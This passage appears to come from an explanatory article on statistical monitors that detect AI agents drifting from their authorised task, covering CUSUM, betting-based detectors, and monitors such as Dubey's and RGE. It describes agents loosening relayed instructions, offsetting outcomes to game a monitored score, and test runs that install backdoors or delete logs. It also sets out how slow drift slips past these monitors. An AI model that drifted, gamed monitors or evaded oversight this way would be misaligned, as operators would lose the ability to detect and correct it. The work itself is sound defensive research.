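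Nautilus Compass scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's actions, so a high AUC shows that it can recognise requests that resemble known mistakes, not that it can detect an agent drifting. Its method for updating the anchors is more relevant to drift.

### Updating the reference or keeping the original

When a user marks an alert as a false alarm, Nautilus Compass multiplies the weight of the anchor that triggered it by 0.7. After five such marks, the anchor has about 17% of its original weight. A user who had got used to a bad habit could therefore gradually switch off the warning about it.

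The system tests both the original anchors and the proposed new set on the same 100 prompts. It accepts the new set if the AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal. Comparing with the original catches small losses that accumulate. If three updates each lowered the AUC by 0.006, each would look marginal compared with the previous version, but the third would be 0.018 below the original, so the system would reject it. The comparison can only catch mistakes that the test prompts cover. The system also records anchor updates in a log designed to reveal tampering.

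*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, instead recommends building a baseline from two to four weeks of data, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it hands cases to people. It advises operators to keep updating the baseline, using weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

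This concern is reasonable because a shop's products and customers change over the months. But AWS also wants its monitors to detect a slowly rising rate of hand-offs, a kind of change that a rolling baseline tends to absorb.

According to AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, a monitor that adapts faster is more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. AWS lets operators exclude periods of known disruption, such as deployments, from the baseline, but they can't exclude drift they haven't noticed.

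The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because AWS is mainly concerned with an agent's work over weeks, when its ordinary workload may change. Within one task, there is less reason to update the reference unless the user has changed the task. Over longer periods, an operator can keep both a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and the original to measure total change. If the total grows too large, a person can investigate whether the business has changed or the agent has drifted. This takes more work than updating the baseline automatically, but without it the monitor will either treat lasting drift as normal or keep raising alarms about legitimate change.

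### Resetting the reference

Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60. A monitor that still uses the old policy will flag refunds that are now valid. The reference should change, but only for the refund period and only from the date of the decision. If the agent approved a refund before the change, 45 days after the purchase, that refund was still an exception. The new refund period also doesn't give the agent permission to email customer records or raise its own spending limit.

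The agent must not be able to make this change itself, so the monitor keeps its own copy of the policy. The agent's report that the user approved the change isn't enough, because an agent may loosen an instruction when relaying it, as one of OpenAI's agents did. The approval should come directly from the user or operator, through a channel the agent can't write to. The agent can still propose a change and explain why it would help.

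An agent could also cause the baseline to be reset without having access to it. If a monitor collects a new baseline whenever a session restarts, a summary replaces the full record, or another agent takes over, it can end up treating drifted behaviour as normal. None of these events means that anyone has authorised a different task.

After an authorised change, a measured baseline may need rebuilding. For new versions of the underlying model, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline and recent records, and validating the agent again before it resumes. A change to the agent's standing instructions also triggers validation. The system compares a digital fingerprint of the instructions in use with that of the registered version and suspends the agent if they differ. Such a long interruption makes little sense when a user only adds a request halfway through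 a task, so the monitor can instead rely on written rules until it has enough new steps to measure.

Authorised changes can also add up. An agent might repeatedly ask the shop to extend the refund period by five days, with a good reason each time. After six approvals, the period would have grown from 30 days to 60, perhaps without anyone having considered a 60-day policy. The monitor should therefore keep the original reference after a reset and show whoever approves the next change how far the policy has already moved.

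### The same choice for side effects

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to measure an agent's side effects, the changes it makes to its surroundings beyond those its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

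Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, and $d$ measures the difference between the two states. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent prevents changes that it didn't cause |
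| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | Offsetting: the agent undoes the good it was asked to do |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing at the latest step | Without a correction, it misses delayed effects |

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer ate it, the world could never return to its starting state. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three kinds of difference measure led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. The third didn't, but only because it gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did. Similarly, a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with its first steps can treat normal progress as damage.

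The inaction baseline solved this, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it failed when the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. With five of the eight variants of the difference measure, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

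Stepwise inaction removed the reason to do this, because it counted each action only once. But it makes the agent's earlier actions part of the reference, as a check against the previous step does. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline by then contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing further, with and without its latest action, and comparing the two futures. They had a perfect model of the grid world to run these simulations, but nobody has such a model for an agent that emails customers.

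These baselines were part of the agent's reward, so the agent had a reason to exploit them. A monitor's score creates that incentive only if someone trains or rewards the agent to keep it low. If the shop trained or rewarded the refund agent to keep down the average number of days past the limit, the agent might offset generous exceptions by refusing valid requests from customers who were only slightly late. The average would look normal even though the agent had treated both groups wrongly.

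Undoing an earlier action can also be the right thing to do. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo points out that the stepwise inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to stop a delayed harm it has already set in motion. Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding an incentive for the agent to offset the effects of its earlier actions.

Doing nothing may not be a safe default either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so an agent whose behaviour is compared with doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

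## Adding up small deviations

A monitor with a fixed reference can measure how far each step deviates from it, but it also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold on single steps raises false alarms on ordinary variation, and a high one misses an agent that stays slightly off course for a long time. Factories had the same problem with machines that slipped slightly out of adjustment. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the deviations, a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

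### How CUSUM works

The total starts at zero. After step $t$ it becomes

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$.

- $z_t$ is the deviation at step $t$. If healthy behaviour has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a measurement $x_t$ gives $z_t = (x_t - \mu)/\sigma$.
- $k$ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step.
- $h$ is the alarm threshold.

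Suppose every step deviates by 0.8, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$. The total grows by 0.3 per step, reaching 3.0 at step 10 and 3.3 at step 11, when it exceeds $h$ and triggers the alarm. A monitor that checked each deviation separately against a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm. If every step deviates by only 0.4, the allowance $k$ cancels the whole deviation and the total stays at zero, however long the run lasts.

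Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula needs both the allowance and the reset to zero. Without the allowance, random deviations would make the total wander away from zero even if nothing was wrong. Without the reset, a period of normal behavior would push the total below zero and delay a later alarm. After 100 steps with no deviation, the total would be −50, and a deviation of 0.8 per step would then take 177 steps to trigger the alarm instead of 11.

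Real measurements vary from step to step, so the allowance isn't a sharp boundary. If the average deviation is $\delta$ and the variation around it is normal and independent, the average number of steps before an alarm is roughly

$$\frac{e^{2a(h+1.166)} - 2a(h+1.166) - 1}{2a^2}, \qquad a = k - \delta.$$

In the example, this gives about 9 steps for an average deviation of 0.8 and 23 steps for 0.4. The smaller drift now triggers an alarm because a few high values can occur close together by chance. This also happens in healthy runs, where the monitor would raise a false alarm after about 119 steps on average. Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer but slows detection.

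Operators usually set $k$ to half the deviation they most want to catch. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof that, with this choice, no other method with equally rare false alarms is faster at detecting a sudden, lasting shift equal to that deviation.

CUSUM can also be applied to the refund agent. Suppose ordinary exceptions at the shop average 5 days past the limit, with a standard deviation of 5 days.

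| Exception | Days past the limit | Deviation $z_t$ | Total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 18 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 23 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at exception 6, and a threshold of 3 on single exceptions raises one at exception 7. The gain is small because this drift keeps growing. If the agent had levelled off at 14 days past the limit, CUSUM would still have raised an alarm at exception 6, but the single-exception threshold would never have raised one.

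A reviewer can also use the total to decide where to start looking. It was last zero at exception 3, so the standard estimate is that the drift started at exception 4, although the agent had been getting more generous since the first exception.

### How long detection takes

Engineers compare these methods by average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a change.

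They often compare CUSUM with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent steps more weight:

$$A_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)A_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latest step has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and a step ten places back about 2%. The monitor raises an alarm when $A_t$ moves too far from zero. The arithmetic is the same as in the model of a reviewer whose standard follows the agent, but here the average summarises the agent's behaviour and the reference stays fixed, so a lasting drift still shows in the average.

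The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for both methods and for a threshold of three standard deviations on single observations. All three can detect changes in either direction. CUSUM uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-observation threshold | CUSUM | Weighted average, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
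| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM catches a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the single threshold, with fewer false alarms. The single threshold is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often run both, according to the chapter. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) compared a weighted average with a single threshold, setting both to give one false alarm per 500 observations. The weighted average took 10.9 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the single threshold took 54.6. They also found that weighted averages and CUSUM perform about equally well, so choosing between them matters much less than accumulating evidence at all.

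An agent's run may be too short for CUSUM to help. The runs in HINTBench average 24 steps, while CUSUM takes an average of 38 to catch a shift of half a standard deviation. It also raises a false alarm every 465 steps on average, so a 100-step run with no drift would have a bit under a one in five chance of setting one off.

Starting the total at $h/2$ instead of zero speeds up early detection. In the textbook's figures, this cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. A monitor could use this head start when an agent takes over another agent's record, since the drift may already have begun.

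All these figures depend on each observation being independent of the last. An agent's steps usually aren't, because an agent that has just read one file is likely to read another. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors should treat a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process, in which earlier responses and feedback affect what comes next. Ignoring this dependence can make false alarms much more frequent. In Bourazas's example, CUSUM should average 200 observations between false alarms, but averages only 38 when neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5.

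The standard remedy is to predict each observation from the previous ones and add up the prediction errors. If the prediction model is good, the errors in a healthy run are nearly independent, and the usual thresholds apply again.

### Scoring surprise in agent runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for AI agents. Its basic version records 43 numbers at each step, in three groups called channels. One channel represents the text of the step, another measures how uncertain the model was about its words, and the third records details of the action, such as which tool the agent used and whether the tool returned an error.

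A small neural network with a memory of earlier steps predicts the next set of numbers. Dubey trains it only on healthy runs, so nobody has to collect and label examples of failure. For each channel, the monitor finds the measurement with the largest prediction error relative to its normal size on healthy runs, squares that relative error, and averages the result over several such networks. This is the step's surprise, $q_t$. The monitor then converts surprise to a deviation from its usual level, $z(q_t)$, and adds it up:

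$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the allowance. Each channel has its own total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three crosses the threshold. Averaging the channels instead could hide a change in only one of them.

To set the threshold, Dubey tests the monitor on healthy runs that the network didn't see in training and records the highest total in each. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is set so that 95% of these maxima fall below it. The 5% rate applies to whole runs, even if the steps within a run depend closely on each other. It holds only for runs similar to those in the sample. A much longer run, for example, gives the total more chances to reach the threshold.

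Dubey tested the method on 2,823 runs in 25 collections. Dubey writes in the introduction that 770 of the runs used real tools, but in a later section that all of them did. The agents were three small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far weaker than current agents, and Dubey had deliberately introduced most of the failures. The monitor caught 66% to 86% of goal drift in four of the five collections that contained it. It caught 48% to 100% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of the runs in which the agent received the wrong document.

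Dubey tested when memory helps by comparing the monitor with a detector that measures only how far the current step is from typical healthy steps. Across 1,002 runs with introduced failures, the monitor's advantage grew with the number of steps left after the failure began.

| Steps after the failure began | Gain in detection rate over the memoryless detector |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
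| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The memoryless detector had the higher AUC on two collections of short runs (0.848 against 0.777, and 0.665 against 0.556). Results with Gemini also suggest that the length of a failure affects detection. The monitor caught 38% of failures in the Gemini runs and 57% in a matching set from an open-weight model, but the Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure began, while the open-weight runs ended after eight. Among failures of similar length, the monitor caught almost the same share in both sets.

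The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding up deviations, because the two detectors differ in other ways. In simulated runs, Dubey found that most of the monitor's advantage came from keeping the channels separate, and that another type of neural network did better when it also kept them separate.

### When drift stays predictable

Dubey used CUSUM because a slow drift leaves each step easy to predict, so the monitor has to add up small errors. The paper's results show the limit of this idea, since slow goal drift evaded every monitor based on how surprising single steps were. The detection rates of 66% to 86% apply to abrupt changes of goal.

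But a predictor works from recent behaviour, so its predictions follow a drifting agent, as a rolling baseline does. In *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that after a sudden, lasting shift, the first prediction error contains the whole shift, but later ones contain only part of it. In the simplest model, where each value is expected to keep a fraction $\phi$ of the previous value's distance from the mean, the later errors are $1 - \phi$ times the shift.

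Suppose $\phi = 0.9$ and behaviour suddenly moves by three times the usual prediction error. Ignoring random variation, the first error is 3 and every later one is 0.3. With $k = 0.5$, the total reaches 2.5, short of $h = 3$, and then falls by 0.2 a step until it returns to zero, even though behaviour hasn't moved back.

A gradual change of the same size leaves even less to add up. If behaviour moves by 0.1 a step for 30 steps, the prediction error at step $t$ is

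$$0.1t - 0.9 \times 0.1(t-1) = 0.01t + 0.09.$$

It grows to only 0.39 by step 30. The allowance is 0.5, so the total never leaves zero.

Predicting each step from the last removes much of the slow drift along with the ordinary dependence between steps. A CUSUM of distances from a fixed reference would continue to grow, provided the final distance exceeded the allowance. However, it would need a higher threshold, because without the predictor, dependence between steps would cause more false alarms.

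A separate problem is how Dubey's monitor measures text. It uses three-character sequences, which is fast but captures little of the meaning. A message approving a refund after 53 days and one approving it after 58 would produce nearly the same numbers, so the refund agent could keep getting more generous without producing a surprising step. Dubey found that only a measure of consistency across the whole trajectory picked up slow goal drift, and only weakly.

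An LLM judge missed different failures than the monitor did. On one collection, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases. Using both would cover more types of failure, though the judge's result on goal drift doesn't show that it would catch a slow change of goal.

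### New models and short failures

The monitor learns what is normal for one agent. When Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools, its AUC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUC rose to 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore needs to recalibrate the monitor on healthy runs from the new model before relying on its alarms. Dubey says the same applies to changes in the tools or in the setting that controls how random the model's output is.

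Dubey also tried the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project. The collection contained 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs of at least four steps. The AUC was a respectable 0.745, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch.

The monitor had little time to collect evidence on most of these failures. Sixty-one percent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and the monitor caught none of them. Only 53 of the 771 (6.9%) continued for at least nine steps. The monitor caught 50.9% of those, while the memoryless detector caught 17.0%. Adding up deviations helped with long failures, but this collection had too few of them for the monitor to be useful.

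### Recomputing answers and rolling back

Some failures can be detected without statistics. In one set of Dubey's tasks, the agent had to gather figures with its tools and report a total. A short program recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received and compared it with the agent's answer. A second check confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
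|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing, plus checking the required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Surprise monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Because there were only 63 healthy runs, the checks' true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.7%. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a fairer test used 120 new runs. In that test, recomputing caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the second check, and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. The checks also worked on Llama 3.1 without adjustment.

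These checks work only on tasks whose answer a program can calculate. They would catch a refund agent that added up its payments wrongly, but not one that paid the correct total on exceptions it shouldn't have made.

An alarm is more useful if the agent can recover. Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and restarted each from the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, but not the right answer, fixed 45%. Adding the details of the error brought no further gain, with 36% fixed.

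Dubey tried five kinds of hint, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than simply trying again. Across all 120 runs, this hint raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke none of the runs that were already correct. Exact checks raised the alarms, so the result is only weak evidence of how well rollback would work with the surprise monitor's false alarms.

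In a smaller test that did use the monitor, a retry fixed four of five cases of goal drift. Rolling back may suit drift because it removes the recent steps that the agent might otherwise imitate. But if the drift began before those steps, the record would still contain some of it, and a rollback cannot take back an email or a refund that the agent has already sent.

### Betting against a healthy run

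When a monitor checks after every step, the chance of a false alarm adds up over the run, even if the rate per check is low. Dubey's threshold accounts for this on runs that resemble the calibration sample. Another family of tests can control false alarms over a run of any length by treating evidence of a change as winnings in a betting game.

The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each step, it bets part of the stake that the step will look worse than healthy behaviour. Its wealth then changes to

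$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t r_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet and $r_t$ is the return. The rules of the game ensure that, if the run is healthy, the expected return is never above zero, whatever has happened so far. It follows that

$$P(W_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If more than 5% of healthy runs reached 20, a bettor who always stopped there would average more than the starting wealth of 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The 5% limit covers the whole run, so the monitor can check after every step without exceeding it.

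For example, suppose a rough check flags 10% of healthy steps. The monitor can multiply its wealth by 1.9 after a flagged step and by 0.9 after any other. On a healthy run, the average multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 1.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.$$

Five flags in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to about 25, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. If drift increased the share of flagged steps to 30%, the monitor would need about 25 steps to reach the threshold. If the share rose only to 15%, the monitor would need more than 400 steps, or about 245 with the best possible bet size.

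*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm of this type that an agent's operator can check after every document search or tool call. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, tested a related method on agent runs. An existing model scores the run after each step, and the monitor compares how likely the sequence of scores would be in an unsuccessful run with how likely it would be in a successful one:

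$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{unsuccessful}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}{p_{\text{successful}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}.$$

If these probabilities were known exactly, $M_t$ would be the wealth from the best possible bets. Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate them, so a threshold of $1/\alpha$ might not keep the false-alarm rate to $\alpha$. Like Dubey, they set the threshold from the highest value in each successful calibration run, but they added a margin for sampling error. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs.

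Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more unsuccessful runs than the alternatives tested. It looks for runs that will end with a wrong answer, so it could miss an agent that drifts from its task but still produces a correct result.

Long periods of good behaviour can delay the detection of a later drift, a problem similar to the one that CUSUM solves with its reset. In the example with flagged steps, the monitor's wealth would typically fall to about 0.2 over 50 healthy steps, and it would have to recover from that loss before the monitor could detect a drift.

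Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with this by starting a new bet at every step. The monitor can track the largest of the resulting stakes, as in CUSUM, or their sum:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

Restarting changes what the threshold guarantees. With a threshold of $1/\alpha$, the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$, but the chance of a false alarm during a run may be much higher than $\alpha$. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) treats these as two kinds of control. A monitor that raised a false alarm at step 1 in half of healthy runs and at step 1,999 in the other half would average 1,000 steps before a false alarm, but it would interrupt half of short healthy runs immediately.

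An operator can still limit the false-alarm rate per run by raising the threshold. For a run of at most $T$ steps, a threshold of $c$ keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below $T/c$. A limit of 5% over 100 steps would require a threshold of 2,000 instead of 20.

Both versions require the average result of a bet on healthy behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a set of healthy examples. The return on each bet is the new item's score minus the average score of those examples. The monitor can also keep changing what it looks for, such as a particular topic in customer reviews, as long as it chooses how to score each item before receiving it and doesn't use the healthy examples to make that choice.

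Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes that an AI system had drafted before and after a model update. At the same false alarm rate, monitors that adapted what they looked for generally detected the changes faster than fixed ones. Thirty healthy examples were enough to control false alarms in these experiments, although the mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of examples grows.

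The guarantee also assumes independent items, which is more plausible for reviews by different customers than for the steps of one agent. To use this method within a single run, a monitor would need healthy examples of each phase of the task and a way to account for the dependence between steps.

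## Comparing the run so far with the authorised task

Adding up deviations helps only if the monitor measures the right ones. A step can be predictable from earlier steps yet unrelated to what the user asked for. RGE, a monitor by He and colleagues, therefore uses the user's instruction as its fixed reference. After every step, it estimates whether the run so far still amounts to the task the user authorised.

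### Role, goal and evidence

The letters stand for role (what the agent may do), goal (what it should achieve) and evidence (what it may rely on). The refund agent would exceed its role if it edited the policy document. It would abandon its goal if it started deciding requests by whatever cleared the queue fastest. It would act without evidence if it granted an exception for a hospital stay that the customer never mentioned. An agent can break any one of these limits while respecting the other two.

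Before the run starts, a language model reads the instruction and lists what must be true for the task to be complete, usually two to six items. He and colleagues call these completion gaps. Each gap has a description, the evidence that would show it has closed, and a label of core or supporting. If the task is to set a computer's volume to maximum, opening the sound settings might be a supporting gap and moving the slider all the way up a core one. The agent can close the gaps in any order, but once every core gap has closed, the monitor can treat further work as possible surplus.

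The monitor calls a language model once at each step of the run. This parsing model reads the task, the earlier steps, the monitor's memory, and the latest action with its result, then fills in a form with fixed choices. The choices for the agent's role are "fully consistent", "mildly unusual", "weakly consistent" and "inconsistent". Other fields cover whether earlier results support the step, whether the step widens the task, and which gaps it may have closed. He and colleagues instruct the model not to judge whether the step is harmful. They also tell it not to accept a goal or piece of evidence just because it appears in the step, since a drifting agent may have invented it.

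When the parsing model marks a gap as closed, fixed rules update the memory only if the current action or its result supports that claim, so an agent can't close the volume gap just by announcing success. The rules then turn the form into three scores between 0 and 1. For example, a "mildly unusual" role fit scores 0.75 and a "weakly consistent" one scores 0.40, with deductions if the step also widens the task. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the deviations $r_t$ for role, $g_t$ for goal and $e_t$ for evidence.

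He and colleagues chose all these numbers before their tests and never adjusted them. An operator can rerun the arithmetic and see which deviation caused an alarm, although the entries in the form still depend on a language model's judgement.

### From deviations to an alarm

The monitor combines the three deviations into one score for the step:

$$u_t = 0.34\,r_t + 0.33\,g_t + 0.33\,e_t + 0.25\,\phi_t.$$

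The last term is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.4, in which case

$$\phi_t = \left(\frac{r_t - 0.4}{0.6} \cdot \frac{g_t - 0.4}{0.6} \cdot \frac{e_t - 0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This raises the score of a step that goes wrong in every respect at once. Two running figures then give the monitor a memory:

$$s_t = 0.85\,s_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad c_t = 0.7\,c_{t-1} + 0.3\,u_t.$$

The total $s_t$ resembles CUSUM, except that it decays by 15% at each step instead of having an allowance subtracted. The average $c_t$ reflects the most recent steps.

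The monitor raises an alarm if $u_t$ reaches 0.75 or $s_t$ reaches 0.65. It also raises one if recent deviations are high enough and the form gives a specific reason to intervene, such as work that continues after the task is complete. The limit on $u_t$ is redundant as an alarm condition because $s_t$ is never smaller than $u_t$, so $s_t$ is already above 0.65 whenever $u_t$ reaches 0.75.

The run in which an agent finished setting a computer's volume at step 4 and then carried on shows how the total works.

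| Step | Role $r_t$ | Goal $g_t$ | Evidence $e_t$ | Step score $u_t$ | Total $s_t$ | Average $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.31 |

At step 5 the agent began to confirm a setting it had already changed. The score was

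$$0.34 \times 0.78 + 0.33 \times 0.50 + 0.33 \times 0.11 \approx 0.47,$$

with nothing from $\phi_t$, because the deviation for evidence was below 0.4. The monitor only issued a warning. Step 6 was less suspicious than step 5, but the total rose to $0.85 \times 0.47 + 0.38 \approx 0.78$ and triggered the alarm. None of the three extra steps reached 0.65 by itself, so a check that applied the same threshold to single steps would have missed them all.

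In another run, an agent answered a question about a company's accounts at step 5 and then made two more cross-checks. The total peaked at 0.636, just under the limit, so the run ended without an alarm, but one more cross-check of the same kind would have triggered one.

The fading total can also miss a small, persistent deviation. If every step scores $u$, the total levels off at $u/0.15$, so a constant score below 0.0975 never causes an alarm. Suppose the parsing model rates each of the refund agent's exceptions as "mildly unusual" for its role and finds nothing else wrong. Then $r_t = 0.25$, $u_t = 0.085$, and the total never passes 0.57, even after hundreds of refunds. An exception 2 days past the limit and one 28 days past it might both get that rating, because the form has no finer category.

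The memory becomes useful once the rating changes. After 20 "mildly unusual" exceptions, the first "weakly consistent" one would push the total to about 0.67 and raise an alarm. Without those earlier exceptions, it would take four "weakly consistent" ones to raise an alarm.

### Scoring steps and scoring runs

The case for these three measures rests partly on a preliminary test by He and colleagues, which used 216 short command-line runs in matched pairs. One run in each pair did the user's task, while the other began identically and then turned to something else, such as installing a backdoor or deleting logs. The best of nine step scores had an AUC of 73.49% (95% interval 68% to 79%), and whole-run scores reached 97% to 99%. Some of the step scores, including the best one, took recent history into account. The best one measured whether a command relied on files and facts that earlier steps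 had established.

The gap between these results makes step scores look weaker than they are. He and colleagues counted every step of a drifting run as bad, including those before the drift began, which were identical to steps in the matching good run. The runs averaged about five steps. If the first two steps of a five-step run came before the drift, a metric that identified the drifted steps perfectly would have an AUC of only 80%.

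The whole-run test was also easier because it used a value near the highest deviation in each run, so one obviously bad step could identify a bad run. The role score alone, which rated each action against the agent's assigned role, reached 92% to 98% when He and colleagues combined it over a run in this way. A fairer comparison would combine the nine step metrics over whole runs too. The result shows that comparing actions with the agent's authorised role, goal and evidence is informative, but it does not show that single steps contain little evidence of drift.

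### Detecting drift while the run continues

The live test used 248 runs that Claude Opus 4.6 produced on 80 tasks, which involved operating a desktop computer, answering questions from company filings, and querying hospital records. The runs averaged 7.9 steps. Eighty were good. Another 81 drifted. Each of these followed a good run exactly up to a chosen step, where the researchers inserted an instruction that led the agent to, for example, take on a wider role or replace its goal. The other 87, which He and colleagues call pseudo-consistent, stayed plausible throughout but did unnecessary work, left part of the task unfinished, or relied on weak evidence.

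They report F1, a score that counts both missed runs and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{bad runs caught}}{2 \times \text{bad runs caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{bad runs missed}}.$$

They also report benign coverage, the share of good runs without an alarm (1 minus the false-alarm rate). With Qwen3.5-9B as the parsing model, RGE caught 23 of 24 drifting desktop runs and raised a false alarm on one of 24 good runs. That gives an F1 of $46/48 = 95.8\%$ and a benign coverage of $23/24$, also 95.8%.

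| Tasks | Parsing model | Drifting runs caught | Pseudo-consistent runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | GPT-4o | 22 of 24 | 30 of 31 | 0 of 24 |
| Desktop | Qwen3.5-9B | 23 of 24 | 19 of 31 | 1 of 24 |
| Company filings | GPT-4o | 26 of 27 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Company filings | Qwen3.5-9B | 25 of 27 | 5 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Hospital records | GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
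| Hospital records | Qwen3.5-9B | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

On drifting runs, F1 exceeded 93% for both models on all three kinds of task, and benign coverage was at least 95.8%. A smaller parsing model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, raised no false alarms but missed more drift in the hospital runs. All three models are well behind current ones, so a newer parsing model might do better.

These are good results for drift that starts suddenly. With Qwen, the alarm came on average 0.83 steps after the turn in desktop runs and 0.12 steps after it in filings runs, and it came at the turn in every hospital run. In one desktop run, an agent added an extra browser command to a legitimate change of settings. The deviations jumped to 1.00, 0.72 and 0.62, and the step scored 0.93, which was enough to raise an alarm without any memory of earlier steps. The drifting runs therefore provide little evidence about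 whether RGE would catch an agent that moves away from its task a little at a time.

He and colleagues also replaced the task description of each good run with one from another task in the same collection. RGE gave the mismatched versions higher deviation scores than the originals, with AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00, so its score depends on what the user asked for.

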